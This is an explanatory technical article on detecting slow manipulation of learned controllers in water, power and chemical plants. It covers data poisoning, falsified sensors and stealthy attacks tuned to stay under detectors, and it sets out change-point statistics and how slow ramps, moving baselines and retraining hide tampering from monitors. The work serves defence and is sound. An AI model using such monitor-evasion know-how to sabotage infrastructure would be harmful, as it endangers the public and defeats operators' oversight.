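# Detecting Slow Manipulation of AI Controllers in Physical Infrastructure

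## Learned controllers and the ways they go wrong slowly

An industrial control system keeps a physical quantity within set limits. It might control the chlorine level in drinking water, the voltage on a power line, or the temperature in a reactor or an office block. Sensors measure the quantity, a computer works out a response, and pumps, valves or motors carry it out. Engineers have traditionally written the computer's decision rules, but some power, water, chemical and building systems now run partly on learned controllers, whose rules come from data or trial and error.

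A learned controller can keep working while its performance gradually declines. Pipes foul, sensors age, or somebody tampers with the data or settings, and the plant runs slightly worse each week. Two kinds of monitoring might catch this. A change-point method applies a statistical rule to a stream of data and raises an alarm when the distribution seems to have changed. An anomaly detector uses a model of the plant's normal behaviour, often a learned one, and flags departures from it. Either is useful only if the alarm comes before equipment, product or people are harmed. Slow deterioration is harder to detect because plants constantly change slowly for innocent reasons.

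### The feedback loop

A village water tank has all the parts of a control loop. Its floor is 10 square metres, and it overflows when the water is 3 metres deep. Villagers draw about 10 litres a second on average, more in the morning and less at night, and a pump refills the tank through an inlet valve near the floor. The water is the process, a level gauge is the sensor and the inlet valve is the actuator. The operator wants a depth of 2 metres, which is the setpoint. The controller runs on a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that reads sensors and drives pumps, valves and motors. Every few seconds the PLC compares the gauge's reading with the setpoint, then opens the valve wider if the level is low or closes it a little if the level is high.

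*Physical AI* (2026) defines this arrangement, negative feedback, as action that reduces the measured deviation, as when a thermostat increases heating because the temperature is below its set point. Since the loop responds to the measurement, it corrects the water only to the extent that the reading is accurate.

Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues describe the control loop with five symbols in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*. The true level is z. The gauge sends a reading y, the controller applies its rule K to y and sends a command u, and the valve makes a physical change v. In a healthy plant, y matches z apart from noise, u equals K(y), and v matches u, but any one of these can fail while the others hold.

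Nobody can observe z directly, so a monitor has to work from a model of the plant. Suppose the flow meters show that 300 litres more entered the tank than left it in the last minute, and the model predicts that the level should have risen 3 centimetres. If the gauge shows a rise of 1 centimetre, the difference of 2 centimetres between the prediction and the reading is called the residual. Residuals are never exactly zero, and much of the work in this field is deciding when they reflect more than ordinary noise.

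### Three kinds of learned controller

In an ordinary plant, an engineer wrote K. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) identifies proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control as the dominant form at this level of automation. A PID rule sets the valve from the present gap between reading and setpoint, the accumulated past gap, and the speed at which the gap is changing, each multiplied by a weight. An engineer chooses the weights, and they stay fixed until somebody changes them. Good weights are hard to choose for complex or time-varying processes, which is a major reason to learn the controller from data instead. But nobody can understand a learned rule just by reading it, and an attacker can influence the controller through the data it learns from. Some learned controllers also keep changing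 after installation, so K may differ from one month to the next.

Reinforcement learning produces a policy, which maps the state of the process to an action. It improves the policy by trying actions and scoring them with a penalty that accumulates over time. For the tank, the state might be the level, the hour and recent demand, and the penalty might combine distance from the setpoint with the pump's electricity use. This trial and error cannot be done on the real tank. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) rules out running partly trained agents on production plants because of safety and cost, and leaves a simulator or historical plant data as the alternatives.

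Many designs keep learning after their initial training. Bloor and colleagues describe a method for bioprocesses that trains a policy at length on an approximate model, then trains it further on the true process; it outperformed a nonlinear predictive controller. *Iterative Learning Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control* (2026) updates its policy with data from each new production batch. Such a controller therefore takes in data from its training set or simulator, from live readings at every step, and from whatever the plant records for the next update.

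In model predictive control, the controller uses a model to forecast the process under many possible sequences of actions, picks the best sequence that stays within the limits, applies only the first action, and repeats with new readings. The model can be derived from physics or learned from data. The *AI4X Roadmap* (2025) lists batch crystallisation, reactors and steam methane reforming among the chemical processes in which engineers have used learned models this way. A learned model is usually accurate only near the conditions that produced its data, and according to the review *Generative Model Predictive Control in Manufacturing Processes* (2025), uncertainty compounds over the planning horizon.

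Mallick, Boca de Giuli and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated Online Monitoring and Adaptation of Process Model Predictive Controllers*, show what maintenance of such a controller looks like. Their test case is a simulated district heating network with five heat loads, where the controller sets the supply temperature every five minutes and plans six hours ahead. They first collect features of performance, such as costs, settling times and margins to the limits, from a period when control was acceptable. Afterwards they compute how far the current features z lie from that baseline, using the Mahalanobis distance

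T² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ),

where μ is the baseline average and Σ holds the usual spread of the features and the correlations between them. When T² crosses a threshold, reinforcement learning adjusts the controller's parameters from live data. If that fails, the scheme fits a new prediction model to new operating data. So this controller takes in data when engineers first fit the model, at every reading, and again at each triggered repair. The algorithm has no step for finding out why the distance grew. With a worn pipe that hardly matters. With a falsified thermometer, the repair would presumably fit the controller to the false readings.

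A controller can also work without a fitted model. Shinohara, Sandberg and Johansson (2026), in *Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data*, study data-enabled predictive control (DeePC), which computes each command directly from a stored recording of the plant. For the tank, the recording would be a long log of valve openings and levels. The method cuts the log into overlapping snippets, each with an earlier and a later part, and stacks them as the columns of a matrix. At every step, it looks for weighted mixes of snippets whose combined earlier parts match the recent valve openings and gauge readings. The later parts, combined with the same weights, give a forecast, and the controller picks the mix whose forecast best meets its objective within the limits. For a linear plant with a noise-free and sufficiently varied log, DeePC gives the same commands as a predictive controller with a perfect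 model. The log is in effect part of the controller, and data enter through both the log and the live window of recent readings.

### Four causes of slow change

Data poisoning is the corruption of the data that a controller or detector learns from. NIST, the US standards institute, lists it in a taxonomy of attacks that covers all the main learning methods, including reinforcement learning. Once a poisoned controller is running, every match in the loop can hold even though K itself is bad. The gauge reads correctly, the PLC sends exactly the command that K prescribes, and the valve carries it out. The residual from a sound physical model also stays small, because the water still behaves as the model predicts. The remaining evidence is in the controller's performance, such as a level that sits off the setpoint, a valve that moves more than it should, or a higher electricity bill. If the controller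 is predictive, its own forecasts are also wrong.

In the worst case, inspecting the stored records cannot reveal whether they were poisoned. Shinohara and colleagues prove that a clean set of records from one plant can be identical to a poisoned set from a slightly different plant, so any test that passes the clean set must also pass the poisoned one. Adding sensors does not help, because without a model nobody knows how their readings should relate to one another. The proof applies only to tests that use the records alone, and it assumes that the adversary knows the plant completely, which Shinohara and colleagues call unrealistic. They propose a way to detect poisoning when some of the records are in protected storage and the live readings have not been tampered with. The controller learns from live operation how the unprotected sensors depend on the protected ones, recomputes the old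 unprotected records, and compares them with the stored version. The reconstruction is exact only under certain mathematical conditions, including a linear plant, and the method was demonstrated on a simulated inverted pendulum.

False sensor readings make y differ from z. *Model-Free Detection and Accommodation of Sensor Faults for a PEM Electrolyzer* (2026) describes the effect on a feedback loop in a machine that splits water with an electric current. If the controller takes no account of the fault, the measured current converges to the setpoint but the true current does not. The operator's screen shows a process that appears to be working normally. In a water-treatment testbed, Urbina and colleagues gave the controller falsely high pH readings, so the acid pump kept running while the real water turned more acidic. Below a pH of 5, the acid damages filtration membranes, pipes and the sensor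 probes. Evidence of the false readings is in the other data, such as pump running time, flows, or readings from a second instrument that measures the same quantity.

Altering the controller's parameters or logic makes the commands u differ from K(y), even though the readings y are accurate. In principle this is the easiest case to detect, since a monitor can run a trusted copy of K on the same readings and compare the outputs. This is a short calculation for a PID rule. If the controller updates itself, the copy must also receive every legitimate update, and a bad update can reach both. Tampering at the valve makes v differ from u, which looks much like a sticking valve in the data.

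Natural drift is slow change with no adversary behind it. Hammond, Soderstrom and colleagues (2025), in *Staying Alive*, define it mathematically. A process has fast variables x, such as temperatures and levels, and parameters p, such as the condition of a heat exchanger, and the two move at different speeds:

dx/dt = f(x, u, p) and dp/dt = ε g(x, p), with ε much smaller than 1.

A neural network that learned the fast behaviour usually contains no information about p. The training data may cover too short a time for p to have changed, or the change may be smaller than the measurement noise, and plants often have no instrument that measures p. The network's prediction error, a residual, therefore tends to grow over time. Bloor and colleagues give the example of a catalyst that gradually loses activity. The same thing happens to a controller when production changes. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the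 American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, list both this model drift and manipulated data among the risks of AI in industrial plants.

### Why tampering can pass for wear

Suppose the pump at the village tank uses 4 per cent more electricity this summer than last. Scale in the inlet pipe would explain it. So would a gauge that reads low, because the tank would be fuller than anybody thinks and the pump would push against deeper water. A changed weight in the control rule could make the valve swing back and forth and waste energy, and a policy trained on poisoned data might run the pump hard at the wrong moments. Engineers can't distinguish these causes from the electricity bill alone. Most would guess scale and would usually be right, which is partly why the other causes are hard to detect.

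Engineers ordinarily retrain or adjust a model when its performance drops, as Hammond and colleagues describe. This improves the model if the drop came from wear, but if it came from tampering, the altered plant becomes the new model's baseline and the growing residual that might have revealed the tampering disappears.

Feedback adds to the problem by compensating for small faults until it no longer can. In *Early warning signals for loss of control*, van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues (2025) cut pieces from the propeller blades of a small drone and flew it 247 times at different levels of damage, both hovering and following set paths. At 10 per cent damage, its flight closely followed that of the undamaged drone and gave no warning that more damage would make it lose control. At 15 per cent it occasionally went out of control in demanding conditions, and near 30 per cent it did so consistently.

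The rotor speeds did carry a signal. As damage grew, each measurement resembled the previous one more closely, a known symptom of systems that recover slowly from disturbance. This similarity was higher in a drone with 10 per cent damage than in a healthy one with an estimated probability of 0.59, where chance would give 0.5. At 15 per cent damage, the probability was 0.76. The signal is therefore clear across many flights but only weak evidence about any single flight. The indicator also needs a healthy baseline, and it doesn't identify the cause of the trouble or show how close control is to failing. Drones and boilers are very different, but both use feedback, which is what causes the masking.

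Sometimes a controller compensates well enough that drift is harmless, and an alarm would be a nuisance. *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing* (Saad Saoud, 2026) simulated a building in which a simple threshold rule switched on extra ventilation when carbon dioxide was high. A reference controller used the true concentration, while the practical one used a noisy, drifting sensor. The two disagreed on 2.59 per cent of decisions with ordinary drift and 7.00 per cent with eight times as much, yet air quality, energy use and comfort barely differed. Smoothing the readings raised disagreement under ordinary drift to 6.31 per cent without meaningfully improving outcomes. The building was entirely synthetic and the drift was random rather than steered towards harm, so the result is weak evidence about sabotage. It does show that a detector can correctly identify a changed sensor and still send a technician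 on an unnecessary visit.

### Detection delay against time to harm

Detection delay is the time from the start of a change to the alarm. Time to harm is the time from the start of the change until equipment, product or people suffer. After the alarm, somebody or something still has to act. An alarm is therefore useful only if

detection delay + response time < time to harm.

Process engineers already apply a version of this test to ordinary faults. EEMUA's *Process Safety Time*, a glossary entry from an association of industrial equipment users, defines process safety time as the period between a failure and the hazardous event if the safety function does nothing. Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, estimate it as

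(value at which the hazard occurs − value at which the alarm sounds) ÷ rate of change.

One of the two clocks starts at the failure and the other at the alarm. PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), from a refining trade magazine, distinguishes them and calls the period that starts at the alarm the available response time. Slow manipulation should be timed from the failure, because most of that period may pass before any alarm sounds.

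An operator needs time to notice an alarm, understand it, decide and act, and the industry guideline that Akintoye and Harrow cite recommends allowing at least 20 to 30 minutes for a safety alarm. They applied this guideline to a distillation column in a simulated petrochemical plant. The column normally runs at 0.6 bar above atmospheric pressure, the alarm sounds at 0.9 and the design limit is 5.3. Despite the wide gap between the alarm and the limit, the pressure climbed so fast when they shut the vapour outlet at the top that the time available fell well below the guideline. The same was true of an overheating compressor and a falling liquid level, so an operator's response to any of the three alarms could not count as protection. Such cases need an independent safety system, which is separate equipment that shuts the process down at fixed limits whatever the controller does.

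In the tank, the physical margin is the metre between the setpoint and the rim, or 10,000 litres. Time to harm is that volume divided by the surplus of inflow over outflow:

time to harm = floor area × (3 m − current level) ÷ (inflow − outflow).

The last column of the table allows half an hour for the operator's response.

| What goes wrong | The true level rises by | Time from 2 m to overflow | Longest useful detection delay |
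|---|---|---|---|
| Surplus of 10 litres a second | 3.6 m an hour | 17 minutes | None |
| Surplus of 1 litre a second | 36 cm an hour | 2 hours 47 minutes | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Surplus of 0.1 litres a second | 3.6 cm an hour | 27 hours 47 minutes | 27 hours 17 minutes |
| Ageing gauge reads lower by 1 cm more each day | 1 cm a day | 100 days | Almost 100 days |

A larger tank or a lower setpoint increases the time in every row of the table. With the level at 1 metre instead of 2, the operator has twice as long to respond, but the village has a smaller reserve. The extra margin helps against all four causes without anyone having to diagnose the problem first.

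In the row with the ageing gauge, the controller holds the reading at 2 metres, so the display stays flat for 100 days until the tank overflows, whereas in the other rows it shows the level climbing. The tank gains 100 litres a day while about 860,000 pass through it. That is far too little for ordinary flow meters to detect, though a second level gauge would show it within weeks. Existing safety monitors estimate the time remaining by dividing the distance to the danger zone by the rate of change. In *Efficient Predictive Monitoring of Linear Time-Invariant Systems Under Stealthy Attacks*, Azzam, Pasquale and colleagues (2021) point out that false readings make both numbers wrong. For this tank, the calculation gives an infinite time to overflow on each of the 100 days. They instead compute all the states the plant could be in without triggering the detector, and measure the remaining time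 from the worst of them.

Counting detections without considering when the alarms came can make a monitor look more useful than it is. *Safety monitoring under stealthy sensor injection attacks using reachable sets* (2023) simulated three stealthy manipulations, in which the attacker knows the detector and keeps its alarm from sounding. An added monitor caught two, but its alarms came 16.5 and 30.3 seconds after the plant had left its safe region, too late to prevent the unsafe state. *Enhancing sensor attack detection in supervisory control systems modeled by probabilistic automata* (2025) counts an attack as detected only if the alarm comes while the system can still block the action that leads to the critical state.

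A slower change increases both sides of the inequality. With a tenth of the surplus, the tank takes ten times as long to fill, but each reading contains only a tenth of the evidence. If detection delay also grew tenfold, the defender would be better off, because the operator would still need only half an hour. If it grew a hundredfold, a slow change could be caught too late even where a fast one would be caught in time. The outcome depends on how steeply delay rises as the change shrinks. Mathematical results describe this relationship for CUSUM (cumulative sum), a change-point method that adds up small deviations over time, and for related methods.

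## What statistical theory says about detection delay

Since the 1920s, when factories began plotting measurements on control charts, statisticians have studied how long it takes to detect a change. The delay depends on the shape of the change. If a residual jumps to a new level and stays there, a jump a tenth of the size can take up to a hundred times as long to detect. If it drifts at a constant rate, a drift a tenth as steep takes only about five times as long. Both results assume a reliable description of normal behaviour, which a slow change can distort.

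### The change-point problem

Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, divide the problem into three parts: a measured random process, an unknown moment (the change-point) when its statistical properties change, and a decision maker who wants to detect the change. At the village tank, the process could be the residual, read once a minute. The residuals scatter around zero while nothing is wrong, and around some other value, perhaps only slightly higher, after the change-point. In Veeravalli and Banerjee's example, the average rises at the 500th reading by a tenth of a standard deviation (the usual size of the scatter), which is too small a change to see in a plot.

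After each reading, the decision maker either raises the alarm or waits for more data. Always raising it immediately would eliminate the delay but make the alarm worthless. Designers therefore set a minimum for the false-alarm interval, the average time between alarms when nothing is wrong, and look for the rule that meets this minimum with the shortest delay.

The choice of interval depends partly on cost. In *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments*, Ghafouri, Abbas and colleagues (2016) choose the threshold that minimises the combined cost of investigating false alarms and of damage that builds up before detection. A disruption to a water network does more harm at hours when demand is high. In their simulations, a detector that was more sensitive at critical hours and less sensitive at others cost the operator less than one with a fixed threshold.

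One branch of the theory, begun by the mathematician Albert Shiryaev, treats the time of the change as random with a known distribution. Few plant operators could credibly specify that distribution for a fault, let alone for sabotage. The other branch, which includes CUSUM, treats the time as fixed but unknown.

### CUSUM

The oldest control chart, which Walter Shewhart designed for factories, compares each reading with fixed limits and ignores earlier ones. It works well for large jumps, but a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation barely changes the chance that any one reading will cross a limit. Detecting such a small shift requires adding readings together, as in the CUSUM method that the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954.

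Each reading x gets a score, the logarithm of a ratio. The top of the ratio is the probability of x if the fault is present, and the bottom is its probability if nothing is wrong:

ℓ(x) = log [ f₁(x) / f₀(x) ].

As Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, explain, the score is negative on average before the change and positive on average after it. CUSUM adds up the scores and returns to zero whenever the total would become negative:

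Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + ℓ(xₙ)), starting from W₀ = 0.

The alarm sounds when W reaches a threshold h.

Suppose normal residuals follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the fault raises the mean to μ. The score for a residual x is then μ(x − μ/2), so a residual is evidence of the fault only if it exceeds half the shift. *Statistical Process Control*, a set of teaching slides (Bourazas, 2026), gives the same rule in the units of the residuals. It subtracts half the target shift from each residual, adds the result to the running total, and replaces a negative total with zero. For a target shift of 1, residuals of 0.2, −0.4, 1.3, 0.9 and 1.6 give totals of 0, 0, 0.8, 1.2 and 2.3.

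Without the reset, months of normal operation would build up a large negative total that a new fault would first have to cancel. The reset also keeps the calculation small, since a PLC needs to store only one number and do a subtraction, an addition and a comparison at each reading.

In return, the designer has to specify both distributions in advance. Records of normal operation can supply the first, but the second is usually a guess about the size of a fault that has not happened yet. Han and Tsung (2004), in *A generalized EWMA control chart and its comparison with the optimal EWMA*, found that a CUSUM tuned to a shift δ was slower to detect the change than a more flexible chart when the true shift was below about 0.78δ or above about 1.38δ. Their result applies in the limit of very rare false alarms.

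### Moving averages and the generalised likelihood ratio

An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart blends each new reading into a running average,

Zₙ = λxₙ + (1 − λ)Zₙ₋₁,

and raises an alarm when Z strays too far from its normal value. The designer needs no description of the fault, only the normal mean and spread for setting the limits, and a value for λ between 0 and 1. A small λ gives the chart a long memory. This is a guess about the fault in another form, since long memories suit small shifts and short memories suit large ones. *Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Simultaneous Monitoring of Mean and Variance* (2025) reports simulations of charts based on moving averages, with a false alarm about every 500 readings. When the mean rose by a quarter of a standard deviation and the spread narrowed by a tenth, a chart with λ = 0.01 took 76 readings on average and one with λ = 0.2 took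 161. When the mean rose by two standard deviations, the order reversed, with 6.3 readings against 3.9.

The generalised likelihood ratio (GLR) method removes the guess by trying everything. At each reading it considers every possible starting time and every possible size of fault, and scores the combination that best fits the data. For a jump in the mean of standardised residuals, this comes down to

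Gₙ = max over k of (xₖ + … + xₙ)² / (2(n − k + 1)),

with an alarm when G crosses its threshold. The designer supplies the normal distribution and the general form of the fault, such as "a jump of unknown size". In Han and Tsung's comparison, GLR beat the other charts at every shift except the one to which the CUSUM was tuned.

The generalized likelihood ratio (GLR) test needs more computation as data accumulate, because the list of possible starting times grows with every reading. Engineers therefore usually restrict the search to a window of recent data. Xie, Moustakides and Xie (2022) point out in *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* that the GLR window has to be at least as long as the detection delay, so slow changes need a long window. They instead estimate the size of the fault from a much shorter window and use that estimate in the ordinary CUSUM statistic. Computation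 is also becoming less of an obstacle. *gridcp* (2026) describes a Python package that adapts a broad range of tests designed for complete recordings to run on live data with little computation.

### The best possible delay

Delay depends on chance as well as on the method. If the CUSUM total happens to be halfway to the threshold when a fault begins, the alarm will come sooner than if the total is at zero. In 1971 the mathematician Gary Lorden proposed judging a rule by its worst-case delay, defined as the largest average delay across all possible times of change and all possible histories of earlier readings. The best rule minimizes this worst-case delay while keeping the false-alarm interval at or above a chosen length γ.

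Lorden showed that CUSUM approaches the best possible performance as the false-alarm interval γ grows, and George Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM is exactly optimal for every γ. So if the readings are independent, both distributions are known and the change is a jump, no other method, including a neural network, can achieve a shorter worst-case delay with the same γ. A learned detector can outperform CUSUM only where at least one of these conditions fails, and most of them do in a real plant.

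The theory also gives a simple estimate of the delay. For large γ,

delay ≈ log(γ) / D(f₁‖f₀),

where log is the natural logarithm and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different the two distributions are. In words, D is the average score of one reading after the fault has begun, or how much evidence each new reading adds. The threshold has to be about log γ, because chance runs in normal data reach a height h only about once in e^h readings. Once the fault begins, the total climbs by D per reading on average. The estimate is the height of the climb divided by its speed.

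For a shift of μ standard deviations in normally distributed noise, D is μ²/2. A shift a tenth as large therefore provides a hundredth of the evidence per reading, and the rule predicts a delay a hundred times as long. Reducing false alarms adds relatively little delay, since doubling γ raises the alarm threshold by only 0.69. These guarantees also assume that extreme readings are rare. *Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination* (2026) develops theory for noise with frequent extremes and for records with corrupted entries, both of which occur in plant data.

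### A faulty sensor as a worked example

Suppose a sensor develops a constant error. The plant produces one standardised residual a minute, the operator accepts one false alarm per 30 days (43,200 minutes), and the CUSUM is tuned to exactly the error that occurs. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2025), in *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, give exact formulas for a residual that arrives as a continuous stream:

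false-alarm interval = (2/μ²)(e^h − h − 1)

delay = (2/μ²)(h − 1 + e^(−h)).

The first formula sets the threshold h, and the second gives the average delay when the total starts from zero, which is the worst case for CUSUM. For a shift of one standard deviation, h is 9.98 and the delay is just under 18 minutes. The last column of the table shows the results of the exact calculation with half as many false alarms.

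| Constant shift, in standard deviations | Exact delay, one false alarm per 30 days | Delay by the logarithmic rule | Exact delay, one false alarm per 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 minutes | 21 minutes | 19 minutes |
| 0.1 | 15 hours | 36 hours | 17 hours |
| 0.01 | 10.6 days | 148 days | 15.6 days |

The logarithmic rule is nearly right in the first row but far off in the last. A detector that raises a false alarm every 30 days on average cannot take an average of 148 days to sound. Ramtin and colleagues, who mainly study adversaries that adapt to the detector, prove that the rule holds only when γμ² is large. The value of γμ² is 43,200 in the first row, 432 in the second and about 4 in the third. As it shrinks towards zero, the delay approaches the average time between false alarms.

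The 10.6-day figure is therefore less reassuring than it looks. The alarm sounds about once a month with a healthy sensor and about three times a month with the faulty one, so an engineer who answers any one of these alarms has little reason to think it is real. Reducing the number of false alarms also lengthens the detection delay, by a minute and a half in the first row but by five days in the last.

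As a constant fault gets smaller, detection delay grows faster than time to harm. In the tank, cutting the surplus to a tenth made the time to harm only ten times longer, whereas the delay rises by a factor of 49 between the first two rows and 17 between the last two. A smaller fault is therefore more likely to be caught too late.

In practice, the detector will rarely be tuned to the fault's actual size. If the CUSUM is tuned to a shift of one standard deviation but the actual shift is 0.1, the average delay is more than six days instead of 15 hours, because most readings fall below half the target shift and pull the total down. Some designers run several CUSUMs side by side, each tuned to a different shift size.

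Individual runs also vary widely around these averages. In an example from Xie and colleagues' survey, a CUSUM with a threshold of 2 detected a shift of 0.1 after 60 readings, and one with a threshold of 1 raised a false alarm at reading 112. By the formulas above, the average delay at a threshold of 2 is about 230 readings, so detection after 60 was lucky. The false alarm was normal, since a threshold of 1 produces one about every 140 readings on average. An operator who needs an alarm before a fixed deadline should consider the longer delays as well as the average.

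### Correlated readings and feedback

The example assumed that each minute's residual is independent of the last. This is seldom true of tanks and pipes, which respond slowly, so a model that predicts too low at 10:00 will probably still predict too low at 10:01. Suppose each residual has a correlation of 0.9 with the one before. After a jump, each new reading adds only about a nineteenth as much evidence as an independent one would. A CUSUM designed for this correlation takes 4.7 days on average to detect the shift of 0.1, compared with 15 hours when residuals are independent. A CUSUM designed for independent readings would raise far more false alarms than expected, because chance runs of high residuals last longer when residuals are correlated.

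The theory can handle correlated readings. In the general version that Xie and colleagues describe, each reading's score depends on the readings before it, and the logarithmic rule still holds under certain conditions, with the long-run average score replacing D. But the designer must then know how the readings depend on one another, both before and after the fault.

A common shortcut is to fit a time-series model and monitor its prediction errors, which are roughly independent. Han and Tsung (2005), in *Comparison of the CUSCORE, GLRT and CUSUM Control Charts*, warn that a constant shift in the original data becomes a changing one in the errors, often a spike followed by a smaller shift. Feedback control has a similar effect because the controller compensates for part of the fault after the first few readings. Han and Tsung simulated growing and fading faults with a CUSUM chart tuned to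 a shift of one standard deviation and a false alarm about every 870 readings. The chart took 8 readings on average to detect a fault that grew from 1 standard deviation to 1.25, and 128 to detect one that faded from 1 to 0.25.

This is the same masking that hid damage to the drone's propellers. It suggests monitoring the controller's commands as well as the plant's output, since compensation that hides a fault in the output should appear in the commands. A fault that keeps fading may never provide enough evidence to be detected. *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations* (Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli, 2021) shows that its guarantee of detection fails if the evidence per reading shrinks as fast as 1/n, where n is the number of readings since the change.

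### Ramps

Wear, fouling and ageing sensors usually produce a ramp, in which the error grows a little with each reading. For a ramp that rises by c standard deviations per reading, the evidence after n readings is about

c²n³/6,

compared with μ²n/2 for a jump. Almost all of it arrives late. Take a sensor whose error reaches one standard deviation after 1,000 minutes, and keep the limit of one false alarm per 30 days. The evidence reaches the required log γ, about 10.7, after 400 minutes. The first 100 of those minutes supply less than 2 per cent of it and the last 100 supply more than half. A jump of one standard deviation would have met the same requirement in 21 minutes. This is why a ramp is harder to catch than a jump to the same final error.

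Setting the evidence equal to log γ gives the delay:

delay ≈ (6 log γ / c²)^(1/3).

Liang and colleagues prove that, as false alarms become very rare, no method can improve on this kind of estimate, and that a version of CUSUM designed for the growing fault achieves it. Their theory covers growing changes in general, including the spread of an epidemic. In *Multi-Sensor Slope Change Detection*, Cao, Xie and Gebraeel (2015) derive a cube-root formula for ramps of unknown steepness across many sensors and find it accurate in simulations.

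The cube root in the formula favours the defender, because a ramp that is ten times shallower takes only 4.6 times as long to detect but ten times as long to reach a given error. Suppose the village installs a second gauge to check the tank's ageing one, whose reading falls a further 1 cm below the true level each day. The operator compares the two gauges once a day and accepts one false alarm per 1,000 days. If the difference between the readings scatters by about 5 cm, the formula gives an alarm after about 10 days, when the error is 10 cm. The tank would not overflow until day 100. If the gauge drifts by only 1 mm a day, the alarm takes about 47 days, but the error is still below 5 cm at that point and the tank would not overflow until day 1,000.

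These figures depend on the two gauges never drifting apart for reasons other than manipulation. If the difference between them normally varies by a few centimetres over a season, weather alone may trigger an alarm at 5 cm. The shallower the ramp, the more it resembles this normal variation, and the formula does not account for that.

Ramps also complicate the calculation because a reading's score depends on when the fault began, which it does not in ordinary CUSUM. The expected error at noon, for example, is larger if the fault began at nine than if it began at eleven. Liang and colleagues give an example in which the second reading is the most likely starting time until a third reading arrives, after which the first is the most likely. The detector has to keep a window of past readings and recompute, because the running total alone is not enough to make that correction.

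Cao and colleagues advise against monitoring the difference between successive readings. Differencing turns a ramp into a constant shift, but that shift is only c, the ramp's increase per reading, and the variance of the noise doubles. In simulated records of a deteriorating aircraft engine, a trend that was plain in the original readings almost vanished after differencing.

Factories mostly use standard control charts to detect ramps, and several studies have measured how well these charts work. *Compute ARLs of EWMA control charts under drift*, Knoth's documentation for a statistics package, includes a table of the average number of readings before an alarm for three EWMA charts, reproduced from results F. F. Gan published in 1991.

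| Drift per reading, in standard deviations | Short memory (λ = 0.676) | Medium memory (λ = 0.242) | Long memory (λ = 0.047) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| 0.0001 | 482 | 460 | 424 |
| 0.001 | 289 | 231 | 185 |
| 0.01 | 82 | 61 | 53 |
| 0.1 | 17 | 14 | 15 |
| 1 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.3 |

Long memory helps most with slow drift and is a slight handicap with fast drift. With the long-memory chart, the error at the time of the alarm falls from about 1.5 standard deviations at a drift of 0.1 to 0.5 at 0.01 and 0.2 at 0.001, as expected from the cube-root formula. In the row for 0.0001, the chart barely detects the drift. The alarm comes after 424 readings, compared with 500 when there is no drift at all, so most of the alarms in that row are due to chance. A longer false-alarm interval would give the evidence more time to build up.

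*Evaluation of control charts under linear trend* (Aerne, Champ and Rigdon, 1991) compared Shewhart, CUSUM and EWMA charts on ramps. Its EWMA figures, which Knoth also reproduces, follow the same pattern. At a drift of 0.01, the EWMA chart with the longest memory took 54 readings to detect it, and the one with the shortest took 71.

A control chart designed for gradual drift can outperform one designed for sudden jumps if it uses past readings as well as the current one. *The Design of GLR Control Charts for Process Monitoring*, a dissertation, found that a generalized likelihood ratio (GLR) chart for linear drift beat the GLR chart for jumps over a wide range of drift rates, provided the drift was linear. When the chart signals, it also estimates when the drift began and how fast it is growing. An engineer can compare that start date with the maintenance log, which may help to separate wear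 from tampering. Charts that judge each reading alone gain almost nothing from being designed for drift, according to *Run length comparisons of Shewhart X charts*.

More sensors provide more evidence, but this shortens the delay less for a ramp than for a jump. Cao and colleagues' formula adds the squared slopes of all the affected sensors. If eight sensors drift equally instead of one, the delay for a given threshold falls to about half, whereas for a jump it would fall to roughly an eighth. Usually only a few sensors show the fault, and the rest contribute noise. Cao and colleagues therefore assume that each sensor has a small probability of being affected, which reduces the weight of sensors with weak signals. If the sensors' noise is correlated in a known way, a transformation can remove the correlation first.

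*A grid-based methodology for fast online changepoint detection* (2025) presents a method that detects jumps in many data streams with a delay within a logarithmic factor of the best possible, even when the number of changed streams is unknown. For a common change across 20 streams, *Sequential Detection of Common Change in High-dimensional Data Stream* (2022) found that CUSUM was fastest for very weak changes and GLR for strong ones, but recommended the EWMA chart overall because it was simple and stable.

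### Baselines that keep updating

All these results assume a fixed baseline for normal readings. Plants change with the seasons, so engineers often use a moving baseline instead, for instance by comparing each day's value with the average of the previous 30 days. With the ageing gauge, this turns the ramp back into a jump. The baseline trails the drift by about half a month, so at 1 cm a day the gap between baseline and reading grows to about 15 cm and stops there, while the real error continues to grow. At 1 mm a day the gap stops at 1.5 cm, well inside the daily scatter of 5 cm. The evidence no longer grows with the cube of time, so the defender loses the advantage a ramp would otherwise give.

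*A Change-dynamic Model for the Online Detection of Gradual Change* (Browne, 2022) describes the same effect in detectors that estimate normal behaviour while they run. The estimate adapts to the first part of a gradual change, so the later part differs little from the estimate and the alarm comes late or not at all. Retraining a learned detector on recent data carries the same risk.

Browne's remedy is to model gradual change directly. A hidden variable represents whether the process is steady or drifting, and the detector estimates the rate of drift along with the other unknowns. In tests on artificial data and on brain recordings from epileptic seizures, the detector found gradual changes sooner and more accurately than models built for sudden ones. The user has to supply a plausible range of drift rates beforehand, which is easier for a familiar cause such as pipe fouling than for one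 nobody has seen before.

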